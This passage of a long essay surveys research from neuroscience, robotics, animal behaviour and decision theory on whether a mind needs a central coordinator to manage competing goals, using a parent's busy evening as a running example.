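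These tests mostly concern selection. They require little arbitration because the examiner has already decided what the goals are and how much each is worth. A better case for studying arbitration is EVR, a patient whom Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described in 1985. Surgeons had removed a tumour and much of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex. His IQ remained very high, but he lost several jobs and could spend hours deciding where to have dinner, comparing the restaurants' menus, seating and atmosphere and driving past to see how busy they were. In 2007 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah found that people with damage in this region contradicted themselves more often in simple choices, for example by preferring one colour to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

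If this is right, making a plan, remembering to follow it and weighing one option against another depend on partly different parts of the brain, so one small region is unlikely to do all the coordinating. A defender of the central coordinator could answer that the coordinator may itself span several regions.

### When routine actions compete

Shallice and the cognitive scientist Donald Norman had already developed a model to explain how a brain could lose its organisation but keep its skills. The model, which they published in 1980 and revised in 1986, has two levels of control.

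The lower level handles routine actions. In the model, the brain stores a *schema* for each familiar action, such as stirring a pan or answering a phone, and each schema has a level of activation. Sights, sounds and other active schemas raise this level. Schemas that conflict, for example because both need the right hand, lower each other's activation. An action starts when its schema's activation reaches a threshold. Norman and Shallice called this competition *contention scheduling*. It is quick and automatic, and it lets people do compatible things at the same time, such as walking and talking.

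The upper level is the *supervisory attentional system*, which becomes involved when a situation is new or dangerous, or when a person has to resist a habit. It influences actions indirectly, by adding activation to some schemas and taking it away from others, and the schemas then compete as usual. Suppose the hissing sauce gives "stir" an activation of 0.8, while the quiet child gives "check the temperature" only 0.5, so the parent stirs. If the supervisory system adds 0.4 to the second schema, raising it to 0.9, the parent goes to the child instead.

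The model explains ordinary slips, such as setting off for work on a Saturday when you meant to visit a friend. The familiar turning activates the schema for going to work, and the supervisory system fails to hold it back. The model also predicts that if an injury weakens the supervisory system but leaves the competition between schemas intact, whatever is in view should control behaviour. In 1983 the French neurologist François Lhermitte described patients who behaved this way, using objects in front of them without being asked. A patient who saw a pack of cards might start to deal.

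For the household robot, Norman and Shallice's design is an auction with a supervisor that sometimes changes the bids. Much everyday coordination therefore happens with no part in charge. The supervisor matters mainly when habit would lead to the wrong action, which is a more modest role than the thesis suggests. But the evening with the sauce, the fever and the phone call is the kind of situation that needs a supervisor, and the model doesn't explain how the supervisor would determine that the child should get the extra 0.4.

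### The central executive and the little person

The psychologist Alan Baddeley found the same gap through research on memory. In 1974 he and Graham Hitch proposed that *working memory*, which holds information while a person is using it, has several parts. One store rehearses sounds, as when the parent repeats the employer's number, and another holds images, as when the parent pictures where the thermometer is. A *central executive* directs attention and divides it between the stores. Researchers soon had a detailed theory of the stores but not of the executive, and in 1986 Baddeley adopted Norman and Shallice's supervisory system to explain it.

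Some of the best evidence for the executive comes from people doing two things at once. In 1986 Baddeley and colleagues asked people with Alzheimer's disease to follow a moving target while repeating strings of digits. They first adjusted each task so that patients and healthy people did equally well at it alone. When everyone did both tasks together, the patients got much worse and the healthy people did not. In 1997 Baddeley and colleagues compared patients with frontal lobe damage who were disorganised in daily life with others who weren't. The two groups did about equally well on the usual tests of frontal lobe function, but the disorganised group had more trouble combining two tasks. So doing two tasks together seems to require more than the ability to do each one.

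Calling it an executive can look like cheating, though, because it raises the same problem as the Swiss army knife's owner. If the executive needs its own executive to decide what to do, the explanation never ends. Philosophers call such an inner agent a *homunculus*, Latin for "little man".

Baddeley accepted that his executive was a homunculus, but defended it as a temporary one, since researchers could list its jobs and explain them one at a time until none were left. In the 1970s, the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued more generally that a team of inner agents explains something if each agent is much stupider than the whole person. This is particularly true if a still stupider team could replace each agent, and so on down to parts that a simple machine could imitate.

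In 2001, Matthew Botvinick, Jonathan Cohen and colleagues proposed how the brain decides when the supervisor should step in. They suggested that it measures *conflict*, the degree to which incompatible responses are active at the same time, and strengthens attention to the current task when conflict rises. With two responses, conflict is proportional to the product of their activations. The product is 0.09 if "stir" is at 0.9 and "go to the child" is at 0.1, but 0.25 if both are at 0.5. A few lines of code can do this multiplication, so it doesn't require a little person inside the head.

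But this mechanism supports the current task whether or not it is the right one. It can help a cook concentrate on the sauce, and might do so even when the cook should be with the child. Efforts to replace the homunculus piece by piece have done well at explaining how people stay on a task, but much less well at explaining how they decide which task is worth staying on.

### Updating, shifting and inhibition

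Akira Miyake and colleagues (2000) tested whether the executive has separate parts. They gave 137 students nine tasks, three for each of three abilities. *Updating* is keeping the contents of working memory current, for example by remembering the last four letters of a growing list. *Shifting* is moving between tasks, such as adding three to one number and subtracting three from the next. *Inhibition* is holding back an automatic response, for instance by looking away from a flash instead of towards it.

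Any one task also measures a lot that has nothing to do with control, such as arithmetic or eyesight. Miyake and colleagues therefore used the statistical overlap between the three tasks in each set to estimate the ability behind them. The estimated abilities correlated as follows:

- updating and inhibition: 0.63
- updating and shifting: 0.56
- shifting and inhibition: 0.42

These correlations would all be close to 1 if there were only one executive ability, and close to 0 if there were three unrelated ones. Squaring a correlation gives the proportion of variation that two measures share, so shifting and inhibition share about 18%, and updating and inhibition about 40%. Miyake and colleagues concluded that the three abilities are related but separable.

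The result suits Baddeley's plan to retire the homunculus, since three modest abilities are easier to explain than one impressive one. But like *g*, it is based on differences between people, so it can't reveal an ability that all the students had to the same degree. Justin Karr and colleagues reanalysed many such studies in 2018 and found that no single model consistently fitted well. They suspected that journals had favoured studies with neat results.

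Miyake and colleagues also had the students trace mazes while naming words. None of the three abilities predicted how well the students combined these two tasks. This was a small part of the study, but doing two things at once is closer to the parent's evening than any of the nine tasks are. Updating, shifting and inhibition may all be necessary for coordination but not sufficient, even together.

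### Knowing the rule and not following it

John Duncan, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, studied a failure like that of Shallice and Burgess's patients, but one that takes only seconds. In an experiment he and his colleagues published in 1996, pairs of characters flashed up side by side, some letters and some digits. People had to read aloud the letters on one side. Near the end of each trial, a plus or minus sign appeared. Plus meant they should now read from the right, and minus meant the left.

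Some people ignored the sign and carried on as before. Afterwards they could state the rule, and could follow it if the experimenter pointed out the mistake. Duncan called this *goal neglect*. It was common in patients with frontal damage and in healthy people with low scores on a test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. People with above-average scores almost never did it.

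In 2008 Duncan and colleagues found that neglect of a rule depended more on how complicated the original instructions had been than on how busy people were when the rule applied. People who had heard about an additional task neglected more, even when they knew they wouldn't have to do that task in the next set of trials. Duncan proposes that people who receive instructions build a mental model of the whole task, and that the parts of the model compete for limited room. On this account, a rule that loses the competition stays in memory but stops guiding behaviour.

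This defines more exactly what it means for a goal to slip a person's mind. It also suggests why adding a phone call to an evening could make a parent forget the thermometer, even if the call takes no time. However, the goals in the experiment didn't conflict, and the participants had no reason to think the sign less important than the letters.

### A network for hard tasks

Brain scans suggested to Duncan where this mental model might be built. In 2000 he and Adrian Owen compared scans from studies of different kinds of difficulty, including resisting a habitual response and remembering more items, and found that much the same frontal regions were active in all of them. In 2013 Evelina Fedorenko, Duncan and Nancy Kanwisher scanned the same people doing seven tasks. In each of several frontal and parietal regions (the parietal lobes are towards the top and back of the head), the harder version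 of nearly every task produced more activity. Duncan calls these regions the *multiple-demand network*.

Duncan thinks the network breaks a complex problem into smaller ones and brings together what each needs. To make soup from the sauce, for instance, a parent has to find stock, thin the sauce and taste it, and each step should occupy the mind only while the parent is doing it. If he is right, the network does much of what a coordinator is supposed to do. But a scan shows only that a region is active, and a region could be active in every hard task because it carries signals or holds information for other regions.

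Brain damage is better evidence that the network is necessary. In 2010 Alexandra Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues examined 80 people with brain injuries. The more tissue a person had lost within the network, the further their fluid intelligence fell below the level expected from their earlier ability. Damage of the same size elsewhere made much less difference. *Intelligence and executive functions in frontotemporal dementia* also reports that damage to this network predicts a reduction in *g*. Frontal damage in general can have a large effect. In *Strategy and suppression impairments after right lateral prefrontal and orbito-frontal lesions*, 25 patients with frontal damage had a median score of 7 on a test of reasoning with abstract patterns, compared with 10 for 28 healthy people of similar age and education. The ranges overlapped widely, though, and at least one patient scored 11.

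These findings cast doubt on the claim that Shallice and Burgess's patients were as intelligent as ever. Standard IQ tests partly measure vocabulary and general knowledge, which often survive brain damage. In 1995 Duncan, Burgess and Hazel Emslie reported three patients with frontal lobe damage who scored very high on such a test but at least twenty points lower on a test of fluid intelligence. The patients who couldn't manage their errands may simply have lost some fluid intelligence that the usual tests don't measure.

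*The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia* (Roca et al., 2014) summarises a series of studies that tested this explanation in people with frontal injuries, Parkinson's disease and frontotemporal dementia. After a statistical correction for fluid intelligence, patients no longer did worse than healthy people on several classic frontal tests, including the card-sorting test mentioned earlier and verbal fluency, in which people name as many words as they can that begin with a given letter. But the patients still did worse on multitasking tests. An imperfect measure of fluid intelligence can't easily explain the remaining gap, because it should have left a gap on the card-sorting test too.

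This agrees with *Strategy application disorder* (Burgess, 2000), which reports that a person's performance on multitasking tests does not always match their performance on card sorting or verbal fluency tests. Volle and colleagues connect the multitasking problem with the rostral prefrontal cortex, at the very front of the brain. They say people with damage there have trouble when they could act in several ways, when nothing around them indicates what to do or when to do it, and when they have to alternate between tasks. They give preparing a meal as one example.

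So the multiple-demand network is the best candidate for a general problem-solver, but managing several open-ended goals seems to require something more. This is a serious objection to identifying the network with the central coordinator. It also supports Hasselberger and Lott's view that solving a difficult problem is different from knowing which problem to work on.

### The whole brain

In *Fifty Years of Prefrontal Cortex Research*, Burgess and Stuss (2017) describe a general move from studying single regions to studying systems that span the brain. Aron Barbey, a neuroscientist at the University of Notre Dame, goes further than most in arguing that general intelligence depends on how the whole brain's connections are organised and doesn't belong to any one region or network.

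In *The network architecture of general intelligence in the human connectome* (2026), Ramsey Wilcox, Barbey and colleagues tested this idea with brain scans and test scores from 831 healthy young adults. They looked for connections that went with higher general intelligence, using both the bundles of nerve fibres that physically link brain regions and how closely the activity of different regions rose and fell together while people lay at rest.

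These connections belonged to many networks, including ones outside the frontal and parietal lobes. Weak links between distant regions were important. Higher intelligence also went with a *small-world* pattern, in which most connections are local but a few long ones let a signal get anywhere in a small number of steps. Some regions seemed especially well placed to push the whole brain into states that are hard to reach.

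Brain connections are related to intelligence, but only modestly. In 2024 Jonas Thiele, Kirsten Hilger and colleagues used connections to predict the intelligence of about 800 adults. Their predictions correlated with the actual scores at about 0.3, which accounts for roughly a tenth of the differences between people. Predictions based on connections across the whole brain were better than predictions based only on the connections emphasized in leading theories of intelligence. Neither study shows that the connections cause differences in intelligence, because years of difficult mental work might also change a person's brain.

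These results mostly answer a different question from Duncan's, so they conflict less than they first appear to. Woolgar and colleagues measured what people lose when an injury destroys part of the brain, while Wilcox and colleagues measured how healthy people differ from one another. Losing a brain region may impair people's performance even if that region has little to do with why some healthy people perform better than others.

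The two accounts conflict only in their strongest forms. General intelligence can't both reside in the multiple-demand network alone and depend on connections throughout the brain. The effects of injuries show that some regions matter more than others, and Barbey's theory allows for this. It gives some regions a special role in moving the brain from one state to another, and earlier research had found many such regions in the networks for cognitive control. In a 2012 study of 182 people with brain injuries, Barbey and his colleagues linked general intelligence to particular frontal and parietal regions and to the fibres that connect them.

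They do disagree about why an injury to the multiple-demand network is so harmful. The injury may destroy a part that directs the others, or it may break the connections through which the others influence one another. In 2012 Caterina Gratton and colleagues found that damage to regions linking several networks disturbed the organisation of the whole brain, including the uninjured side, while damage to less connected regions did not. Similarly, cutting the wires that carry the second household robot's bids would look just like the loss of a scheduler. Injuries show that some parts of the brain matter far more than others for managing several goals, but a part can matter that much without directing the others.

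## Can many specialised parts act together with nothing in charge?

Engineers can build a machine with no part in charge and test how much it can do, which neurologists can't do with a brain. Some animals also seem to manage with a weak coordinator or none. These cases show how far coordination among equals can go and where it starts to fail, but they don't settle how people handle competing demands, such as a sick child and a phone call on the same evening.

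### Robots built in layers

Until the mid-1980s, most mobile robots had a central planner. Sensors supplied data for a model of the room, the planner used the model to work out a series of moves, and a third component carried them out. Planning was so slow that the room could change before the robot moved. If one move went wrong, the robot carried out the rest of the plan in the wrong place. Gat (1998) recounts in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that engineers called the result "running researcher syndrome", because somebody had to chase the robot and press its emergency stop.

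Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), designed robots without a planner. His design, published in 1986 and defended in a 1991 paper, builds a robot from layers, each of which connects sensors to motors and produces one kind of behaviour by itself. The lowest layer of an early robot called Allen kept it from hitting things. The next layer made it wander, and the one above that made it head for distant places. A higher layer takes control by replacing a signal on one of the lower layer's wires with its own. The lower layer keeps running, so Allen could still dodge people while crossing a room.

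No layer holds a plan for the whole robot. Brooks thought that people watching such a robot would assume it had central control, although it was a collection of competing behaviours. *Intelligence without Representation*, a history that shares its title with his 1991 paper, quotes his later clarification that a robot may contain partial models of the world. He did reject any explicit representation of its goals.

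The most ambitious of these robots, Herbert, was meant to fetch drink cans from offices. Its parts coordinated largely by sensing physical events instead of sending each other messages. The arm's controller monitored the wheels and started to reach when they stopped turning, with no signal from the part that drove Herbert up to the can. The hand closed when something came between its fingers. This is a simple kind of combination, since the wheels' motion guided the arm, but it works only if stationary wheels always mean there is a can to pick up. Gat quotes a 1991 critique by an engineer named Hartley, who found that very similar situations could call for different actions depending on the context. Gat also found no record that Herbert ever completed a whole can-fetching task without a mistake.

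Brooks's layers settle conflicts by a fixed order of priority. If an engineer gave the parent's robot a layer for the stove, a layer for the child and a top layer for the telephone, it would always answer the phone, even when the child or the stove was more urgent. Reversing the order would make it fail in other situations instead. The robot needs no arbitrator because the engineer has decided in advance which layer takes priority, but the more goals the robot has, the harder it is to find an order that works.

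Later robots returned partway to central control. Tooth, a small robot from 1989, also had layers, but its higher layers advised the lower ones instead of overriding them. It collected foam cups in dozens of trials without failing, but giving it a different task meant rewriting its program. At least three groups then independently found much the same solution. They added a slow planner and a *sequencer*, a part that chooses which simple behaviour the robot should run next. This is some evidence that a part for selection is useful. It is weaker evidence that robots need one, because the teams were small and used computers from around 1990, and Herbert's task was much harder than Tooth's.

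*Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (Kirsh, 1991) makes a different objection to Brooks. Kirsh accepted that a creature can do a startling amount without reasoning, but thought it could only go so far without concepts. If he is right, Brooks's robots may have fallen short because they lacked concepts, such as the concept of a can, and a coordinator alone wouldn't have helped them.

### Minsky's agencies

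Marvin Minsky, who also worked at MIT, tried to explain how the parts of a mind could settle their own disputes. In Edge's *Smart Machines*, he recalls that some early AI programs played chess and others recognised printed letters, but nobody had a good idea how to make them work together. His book *The Society of Mind* (1986) describes a mind made of simple, unintelligent *agents* that form larger groups called *agencies*.

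In *Conflict*, a section of Minsky's book, a child is playing with blocks. Two agents, Builder and Wrecker, conflict over whether the tower is high enough yet. Builder makes it taller, and Wrecker knocks it down. Both belong to Play-with-Blocks, which competes with Play-with-Dolls and Play-with-Animals for control of Play, and Play competes with Eat and Sleep. Minsky assumes that the longer Builder and Wrecker conflict, the weaker Play-with-Blocks becomes against its rivals. If the conflict continues, it weakens Play as well, and the child goes off to eat or sleep. Minsky's *Glossary of Terms* lists this rule as the Principle of Non-Compromise.

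In Minsky's society of mind, most agents have some control over the agents below them, and what he calls a B-brain can supervise another part of the brain without understanding that part's work. But in his example, the agents Eat, Sleep and Play have no manager above them, so they compete and the strongest takes control.

Minsky's principle would stop a child from standing in front of a half-built tower all day, but it would work badly for a parent nursing a sick child. If one of the parent's nursing agents works to wake the child for a drink while another works to let her sleep, the principle implies that their conflict weakens nursing as a whole, so cooking or answering the telephone takes over. Yet the parent's uncertainty about how to help doesn't make the child less important, and if anything she needs more of the parent's time. The principle ends conflicts, but it doesn't make the most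 important goal more likely to win.

### How a swarm chooses a home

Honeybees are the best-studied example of a group decision without a leader. In spring, several thousand workers leave their hive with the queen and cluster nearby, often on a branch. The queen does not choose where they go next. Several hundred of the oldest workers, the scouts, search the area for a hollow to live in.

The zoologist Martin Lindauer discovered how scout bees report what they find. *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms*, by Seeley, Visscher and Passino, describes how he noticed bees on a swarm performing the waggle dance, which foragers use in the hive to direct others to food. These dancers carried no nectar or pollen, so he wondered whether they were scouts advertising nest sites, and he found that they were.

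A honeybee scout repeats her dance more times for a better nest site. After each return visit she makes about fifteen fewer circuits, on average, until she stops. Suppose one scout starts with 90 circuits for a roomy hollow and another starts with 30 for a cramped one. The first makes 90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 315 circuits in total, and the second makes 30 + 15 = 45. The better site's advantage therefore grows from three times as many circuits in the first dance to seven times as many overall. Scouts who follow a dance inspect the site before dancing for it themselves, so support for the better site builds up faster, even though hardly any scout has visited both.

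Honeybee swarms can choose good nest sites without a leader. When Seeley and Susannah Buhrman offered each of five swarms one ideal nest box and four mediocre ones, four swarms chose the ideal box.

However, if scouts only danced, two good sites might stay tied. In *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, Seeley and five colleagues (2011) studied how swarms avoid this. They set up two identical nest boxes on an island with no natural hollows, and marked scouts with pink paint at one box and yellow paint at the other. Back at the swarm, scouts butted dancers with their heads while giving a short buzz, the *stop signal*. A dancer usually ignored a single signal, but became more likely to stop dancing as the signals added up.

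Scouts mostly send stop signals to dancers advertising a rival box. While the two swarms were deciding, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts who had visited the other box and 24 from scouts who had visited the same box. In two other swarms, which had only one box to consider, 26% of dancers received stop signals, compared with 66% when there were two boxes.

In the team's mathematical model, if scouts interrupted every dancer they met, two equally good sites would end up with equal numbers of supporters, and the swarm might never leave. If scouts interrupt only dancers for the other site, and do it often enough, a small lead grows until one site wins. Chance determines the winner when the sites are equally good. When one site is sufficiently better, the model predicts that the swarm will settle on it.

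The scouts detect the outcome at the nest site itself. When roughly twenty to thirty of them are there at once, which biologists call a *quorum*, scouts return to the swarm and make a piping sound, and the other bees warm up their flight muscles. From then on, scouts give stop signals to dancers for both sites. In the two-box trials, dancers received 185 of these signals from scouts for the other site and 210 from scouts for their own. The signals end recruitment and help ensure that all the scouts are back in the cluster when the swarm takes off.

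Seeley's team points out that in some models of the brain, groups of neurons similarly gather evidence for different options and inhibit one another until one group reaches a threshold. But a swarm's problem is much easier than the parent's. The scouts differ only about which hollow is best, because they are all looking for a home for the same colony. They also report in a common unit, circuits of dance. Each scout weighs the size of the hollow against other features, such as the size of its entrance, before she starts to dance, so the hardest part of arbitration, converting one kind of value into another, happens inside a single bee.

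A bee colony pursues several goals at once, with no bee assigning the jobs. Some workers feed larvae while others guard the entrance or fetch nectar. But the colony can do all this at the same time because it has thousands of bodies.

### Eight arms

About two-thirds of an octopus's roughly 500 million neurons are in its arms. In 2001 Germán Sumbre, Binyamin Hochner and colleagues cut the connection between an octopus's brain and one of its arms, then stimulated the arm. It stretched out with much the same rolling movement that an intact octopus uses to reach for something. The arm evidently contains most of what it needs to produce the movement, and the brain may only have to start the movement and set its direction.

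The octopus also has a central brain, which can direct an arm in detail. In 2011 Tamar Gutnick and colleagues placed food in one of three compartments of a transparent maze. To reach it, an octopus had to send an arm up through a tube and out of the water, where the arm couldn't follow the taste of the food, so the octopus had to guide the arm by sight. Six of the seven animals learned to do this.

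The octopus is a good example of distributed skill but a much less clear example of distributed coordination. Like the parent's two devices, each arm can do a complicated job well. But when a predator appears, all eight arms have to stop hunting and leave together, and nobody has shown that they can do this without something in charge.

### A workspace with no manager

In a global workspace, specialised parts compete to fill a limited store. This is a better model for a mind with many goals because each part can use what any other has found. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the global workspace in 1988 as a theory of consciousness, but the idea came from engineering.

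In 1959 Oliver Selfridge described Pandemonium, a design for a machine that recognises letters using simple programs he called demons. Some detect features such as a crossbar or a slanting line. Others represent whole letters, and each "shrieks" more loudly the more of its letter's features are present. A final demon picks the loudest. Allen Newell, who co-wrote the 1958 chess paper, adapted this picture in 1962. He imagined workers around a *blackboard*, who all read everything on it and add to it whenever they have something useful to contribute.

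One of the most famous blackboards was in Hearsay-II, a speech recogniser that engineers at Carnegie Mellon University built in the 1970s. Some modules proposed syllables, others proposed words and phrases, and each could build on the guesses that others had posted on the blackboard. The system still needed a way to choose which module to run next, so it also had something close to a central coordinator, a scheduler that ranked the waiting jobs.

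Baars's theory has no such scheduler. In his account, roughly the following happens if the child coughs while the parent is thinking about the sauce.

1. Many specialised parts of the brain are working at once, mostly without the parent's awareness. The part that has picked up the cough competes with the part that is keeping track of the sauce.
2. The cough wins, and information about it enters the workspace. Only a little fits at a time, so the sauce drops out.
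3. The workspace broadcasts the cough to all the other parts.
4. Each part responds in its own way. Memory may supply the fact that the child coughed all last night, and the part that plans meals may supply soup. These responses then compete to enter the workspace in their turn.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a version of global workspace theory for the brain. In their version, the workspace consists of neurons with long connections, many of them in the prefrontal and parietal regions. Information enters it in a sudden burst of self-sustaining activity that they call *ignition*.

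All the information in the workspace passes through one place, but nothing there decides what to do with it, just as a notice board in a shared kitchen doesn't manage the people who read it. This makes the workspace very good at combining information from different parts. The cooking part can use information about the sore throat even if nobody foresaw that it would need it.

The workspace is less good at the other two jobs. It selects what to broadcast, but which action the parent takes depends on a further competition among the responses. It also arbitrates poorly, because the strongest signal wins whether or not it matters most, as in Sperber's account of competing modules. Baars partly dealt with this by proposing that a person's goals influence the competition from behind the scenes, like a theatre director. That seems plausible, but the director then has to settle which goal should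 come first.

### Keeping the bids accurate

If the strongest signal wins, every part does better by strengthening its own. The computer scientists Lenore and Manuel Blum addressed this problem in the Conscious Turing Machine, a formal model of the workspace that expressly has no central executive.

In the Blums' model, a huge number of processors each submit a small piece of information at every tick of a clock, along with a number for its importance. The pieces compete in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. Each match is a weighted coin toss, so a piece with twice its rival's number is twice as likely to win. The winner enters the next round with the sum of the two numbers.

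Suppose the sauce has a value of 2, the fever 5 and the phone 3. If the fever meets the sauce first, it wins with probability 5/7 and takes their combined value of 7 into its match with the phone, which it wins with probability 7/10. Its overall chance is 5/7 × 7/10 = 1/2, which is its share of the total value, 5 out of 10. If the fever met the phone first, its chance would be 5/8 × 8/10, which is also 1/2. The order of the matches doesn't affect the chances, so no part has to arrange them carefully.

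A processor could still gain an unfair advantage by inflating its number. If the phone's processor submitted 6 instead of 3, the phone's chance would rise from 30% to about 46%. To correct this, the Blums have each processor run a learning procedure on itself. After the broadcast, the procedure compares the processor's number with what happened. It reduces the weight of the processor's future numbers if this one overstated the importance of its information, and increases that weight if the processor was right but the machine didn't use its information. For instance, if the phone's processor has lost half its weight after a run of trivial calls, a 6 counts as 3 again.

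Feedback works when events show which processor was right. A prediction that the sauce will burn can soon be checked. Feedback works less well for arbitration, because events may never show whether the phone call was worth ten minutes of the child's evening. The standard for judging the call differs between the job and the child, so the processors concerned could each get good feedback and still bid against each other as strongly as before.

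### Testing the workspace in the brain

In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published in *Nature* a large test of whether the brain has the kind of workspace Dehaene and Changeux describe. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agree in advance which results would count against them. The rival theory was Giulio Tononi's *integrated information theory*, which identifies consciousness with the way a system's parts affect one another as a unified whole. Its supporters expect the basis of conscious experience to lie mainly towards the back of the brain.

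The consortium showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Participants pressed a button only when they saw particular target pictures. They clearly saw the other pictures too, so the researchers could study seeing separately from responding. The researchers measured brain activity with two kinds of scanner and, in people with epilepsy, with electrodes that surgeons had already placed inside the skull.

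Supporters of the workspace theory predicted that prefrontal regions would carry information about what a person was seeing, and that one ignition would occur when a picture appeared and another when it disappeared. Activity in these regions did distinguish between some categories of things people were looking at, such as faces and objects, and the regions linked up briefly with visual regions, as the theory predicts. But they didn't reliably carry some other details that people could see clearly, such as which way a face was turned. The consortium also found hardly any sign of the second ignition.

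Integrated information theory predicted the duration of activity better, since some regions at the back of the brain stayed active for as long as the picture was shown. But its supporters had also predicted that regions there would stay synchronised with one another the whole time, and the consortium didn't find this.

The missing ignition is a real problem for the workspace theory, although a defender could argue that people barely noticed when a picture they didn't need disappeared. The experiment matters less for the question of coordination than its size suggests. Participants looked at one picture at a time and had one trivial task, so the results can't show how well a broadcast helps people handle competing goals.

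Whether a workspace makes a system conscious is also a separate question. On Tononi's theory, a conventional computer running a perfect copy of Baars's workspace would have almost no consciousness. The copy could still help the computer's modules work together.

### The case for a central switch

Even if every part of the brain receives information about the child's cough, the parent has only two hands, and different parts may prompt actions that can't be done at the same time. Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999) argue in *The basal ganglia* that vertebrates evolved a central switch to solve this problem. The basal ganglia are clusters of neurons deep in the brain that receive inputs from almost all of the cortex.

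Their argument starts with an animal that can feed, drink or flee, but only one at a time. It needs to switch quickly and completely, because continuing to eat while trying to flee could be fatal. It also needs to avoid *dithering*. If it is about equally hungry and thirsty, a few mouthfuls of food make it slightly more thirsty than hungry, so it walks to the water, takes a few sips, and walks back. A switching mechanism can prevent this by favouring whatever the animal is already doing.

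The animal could manage without a switch if each behaviour inhibited all the others directly, as rival groups of scouts do. But each of *n* behaviours would then need a connection to each of the other *n* − 1, for a total of *n*(*n* − 1). With a central switch, each behaviour needs only one connection to the switch and one back, for a total of 2*n*, which grows much more slowly as behaviours are added. Redgrave and colleagues take this count from earlier work by David McFarland and others.

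| Competitors | Direct inhibition, *n*(*n* − 1) | Central switch, 2*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 90 | 20 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 200 |

With three competitors, the switch needs as many connections as direct inhibition does. With a hundred, direct inhibition needs almost fifty times as many as the switch, and adding one more competitor takes another 200 connections instead of two. Neural activity uses a lot of energy, so evolution should favour the design that uses less. Prescott later suggested that central structures for selection may have been a "forced move" as vertebrate brains grew. Redgrave and colleagues also argue that separating selection from everything else makes a brain easier to improve, because a change to the circuits for feeding is then less likely to disrupt the choice between feeding and fleeing.

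The wiring of the basal ganglia fits this account fairly well. Their output normally holds back the brain's movement systems, like a set of brakes. When one action wins, the basal ganglia release its brake and keep the others on. When experimenters used drugs to release the brake on a region that turns a rat towards things, the rats seemed unable to stop themselves from turning towards anything that touched their whiskers and, if possible, biting it. When all the brakes stay on, an animal hardly moves unless something very striking happens.

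This count is the best evidence in the section for a central part that does some coordination, but it doesn't establish that human-like intelligence requires a central coordinator. It shows that direct inhibition needs many connections, not that distributed coordination is impossible or always needs so many. Scout bees need no fixed connections, because any scout can walk over to any dancer. For a hundred competitors, the Blums' tournament needs 298 connections, with two into each of its 99 matches and a hundred to broadcast the result. That is much closer to the 200 needed with a central part than to the 9,900 needed for direct inhibition.

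The switch also has very little to do. Each competitor sends a signal of its own urgency, and the switch lets the strongest through. The signals must share a common scale, which Redgrave and colleagues think may be the overall intensity of each competitor's neural firing. Evolution and learning set the strengths of these signals, and much of the arbitration happens before they reach the basal ganglia. Redgrave and colleagues also expect much of the selection to happen elsewhere in the brain, with no centre, and suggest that even within the basal ganglia, selection may result from competitors inhibiting one another.

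### One body and not enough time

All these systems have to select because something is scarce. Redgrave and colleagues say a selection problem arises when two or more systems need the same limited resource at once. People can walk and chew gum at the same time because they use different muscles for each. The parent has to choose between the stove and the sofa because one body can't be in both places at once and dinner has to be ready by seven.

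Machines may not have this problem to the same degree. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, traces much of what is distinctive about human intelligence to three limits. People have little time to learn, one brain with fixed computing power, and no way to copy one brain's contents directly into another. Machines need not share any of these limits. Engineers can add computing power, copy what one machine has learned into others, and have one intelligence control several bodies.

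Griffiths thinks that even our habit of dividing a problem into smaller goals comes from a shortage of computing power. People who solve a Rubik's cube quickly do it in stages, such as finishing one side first, and take about fifty moves. A machine with enough computing power can find the shortest solution from any position, which never takes more than twenty moves and needn't pass through any stage a person would recognise. It might likewise plan a whole evening at once, instead of treating "finish the sauce" and "check the child" as separate, competing goals.

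Suppose the household robot has three bodies. One stirs the sauce, one sits with the child and one talks to the employer. The robot no longer has to do most of the selecting, because nothing has to choose which of these tasks to do at twenty past six. It still has to combine information, because the body at the stove needs the information about the sore throat, but the three bodies can share it almost at once.

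The three bodies still need some arbitration because they share a house. The child can only swallow smooth soup, but the blender would wake her just after she has fallen asleep. The employer may want the parent to promise to travel tomorrow, when the child wants the parent at home. Another pair of hands wouldn't help with either problem. Something in the system, or some process among its parts, has to settle how much a night's sleep matters compared with a hot dinner.

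## Does pursuing many goals rationally require one ranking of them all?

It is doubtful that rational choice among many goals requires a single ranking, and a system can have such a ranking without having a part that does the ranking. To weigh a child's sleep against a hot dinner, a central coordinator would seem to need a ranking of everything that could happen that evening. An agent like Montemayor's, which ranks its needs by value, has something similar. If rationality did require such a ranking, and only a central part could supply it, there would be a strong argument that human-like intelligence requires a central coordinator.

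### Four conditions and one number

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known result about when a ranking exists. It concerns preferences between *lotteries*, which give each possible outcome a probability. An outcome can be as large as a whole evening. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) requires an agent's preferences to meet four conditions.

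- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Continuity*: if Y falls between X and Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- *Independence*: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of the two the agent prefers.

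If an agent meets all four, there is a *utility function*, *u*, which gives every outcome a number, and the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

where each p is the probability of the outcome x beside it.

Suppose the parent's best evening is one with soup on the table and a settled child, the worst is one with soup and a crying child, and an evening with toast and a settled child falls in between. The parent would be equally happy with the toast evening for certain or with a gamble that has an 80% chance of the best evening and a 20% chance of the worst. If the best evening has a utility of 1 and the worst 0, the toast evening has a utility of 0.8. So the parent should try to cook and nurse at once if that works nine times in ten, but make toast if it works only seven times in ten. The parent has ranked the evenings without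 ranking "dinner" and "the child" separately, and the trade-off between them appears only in the 0.8.

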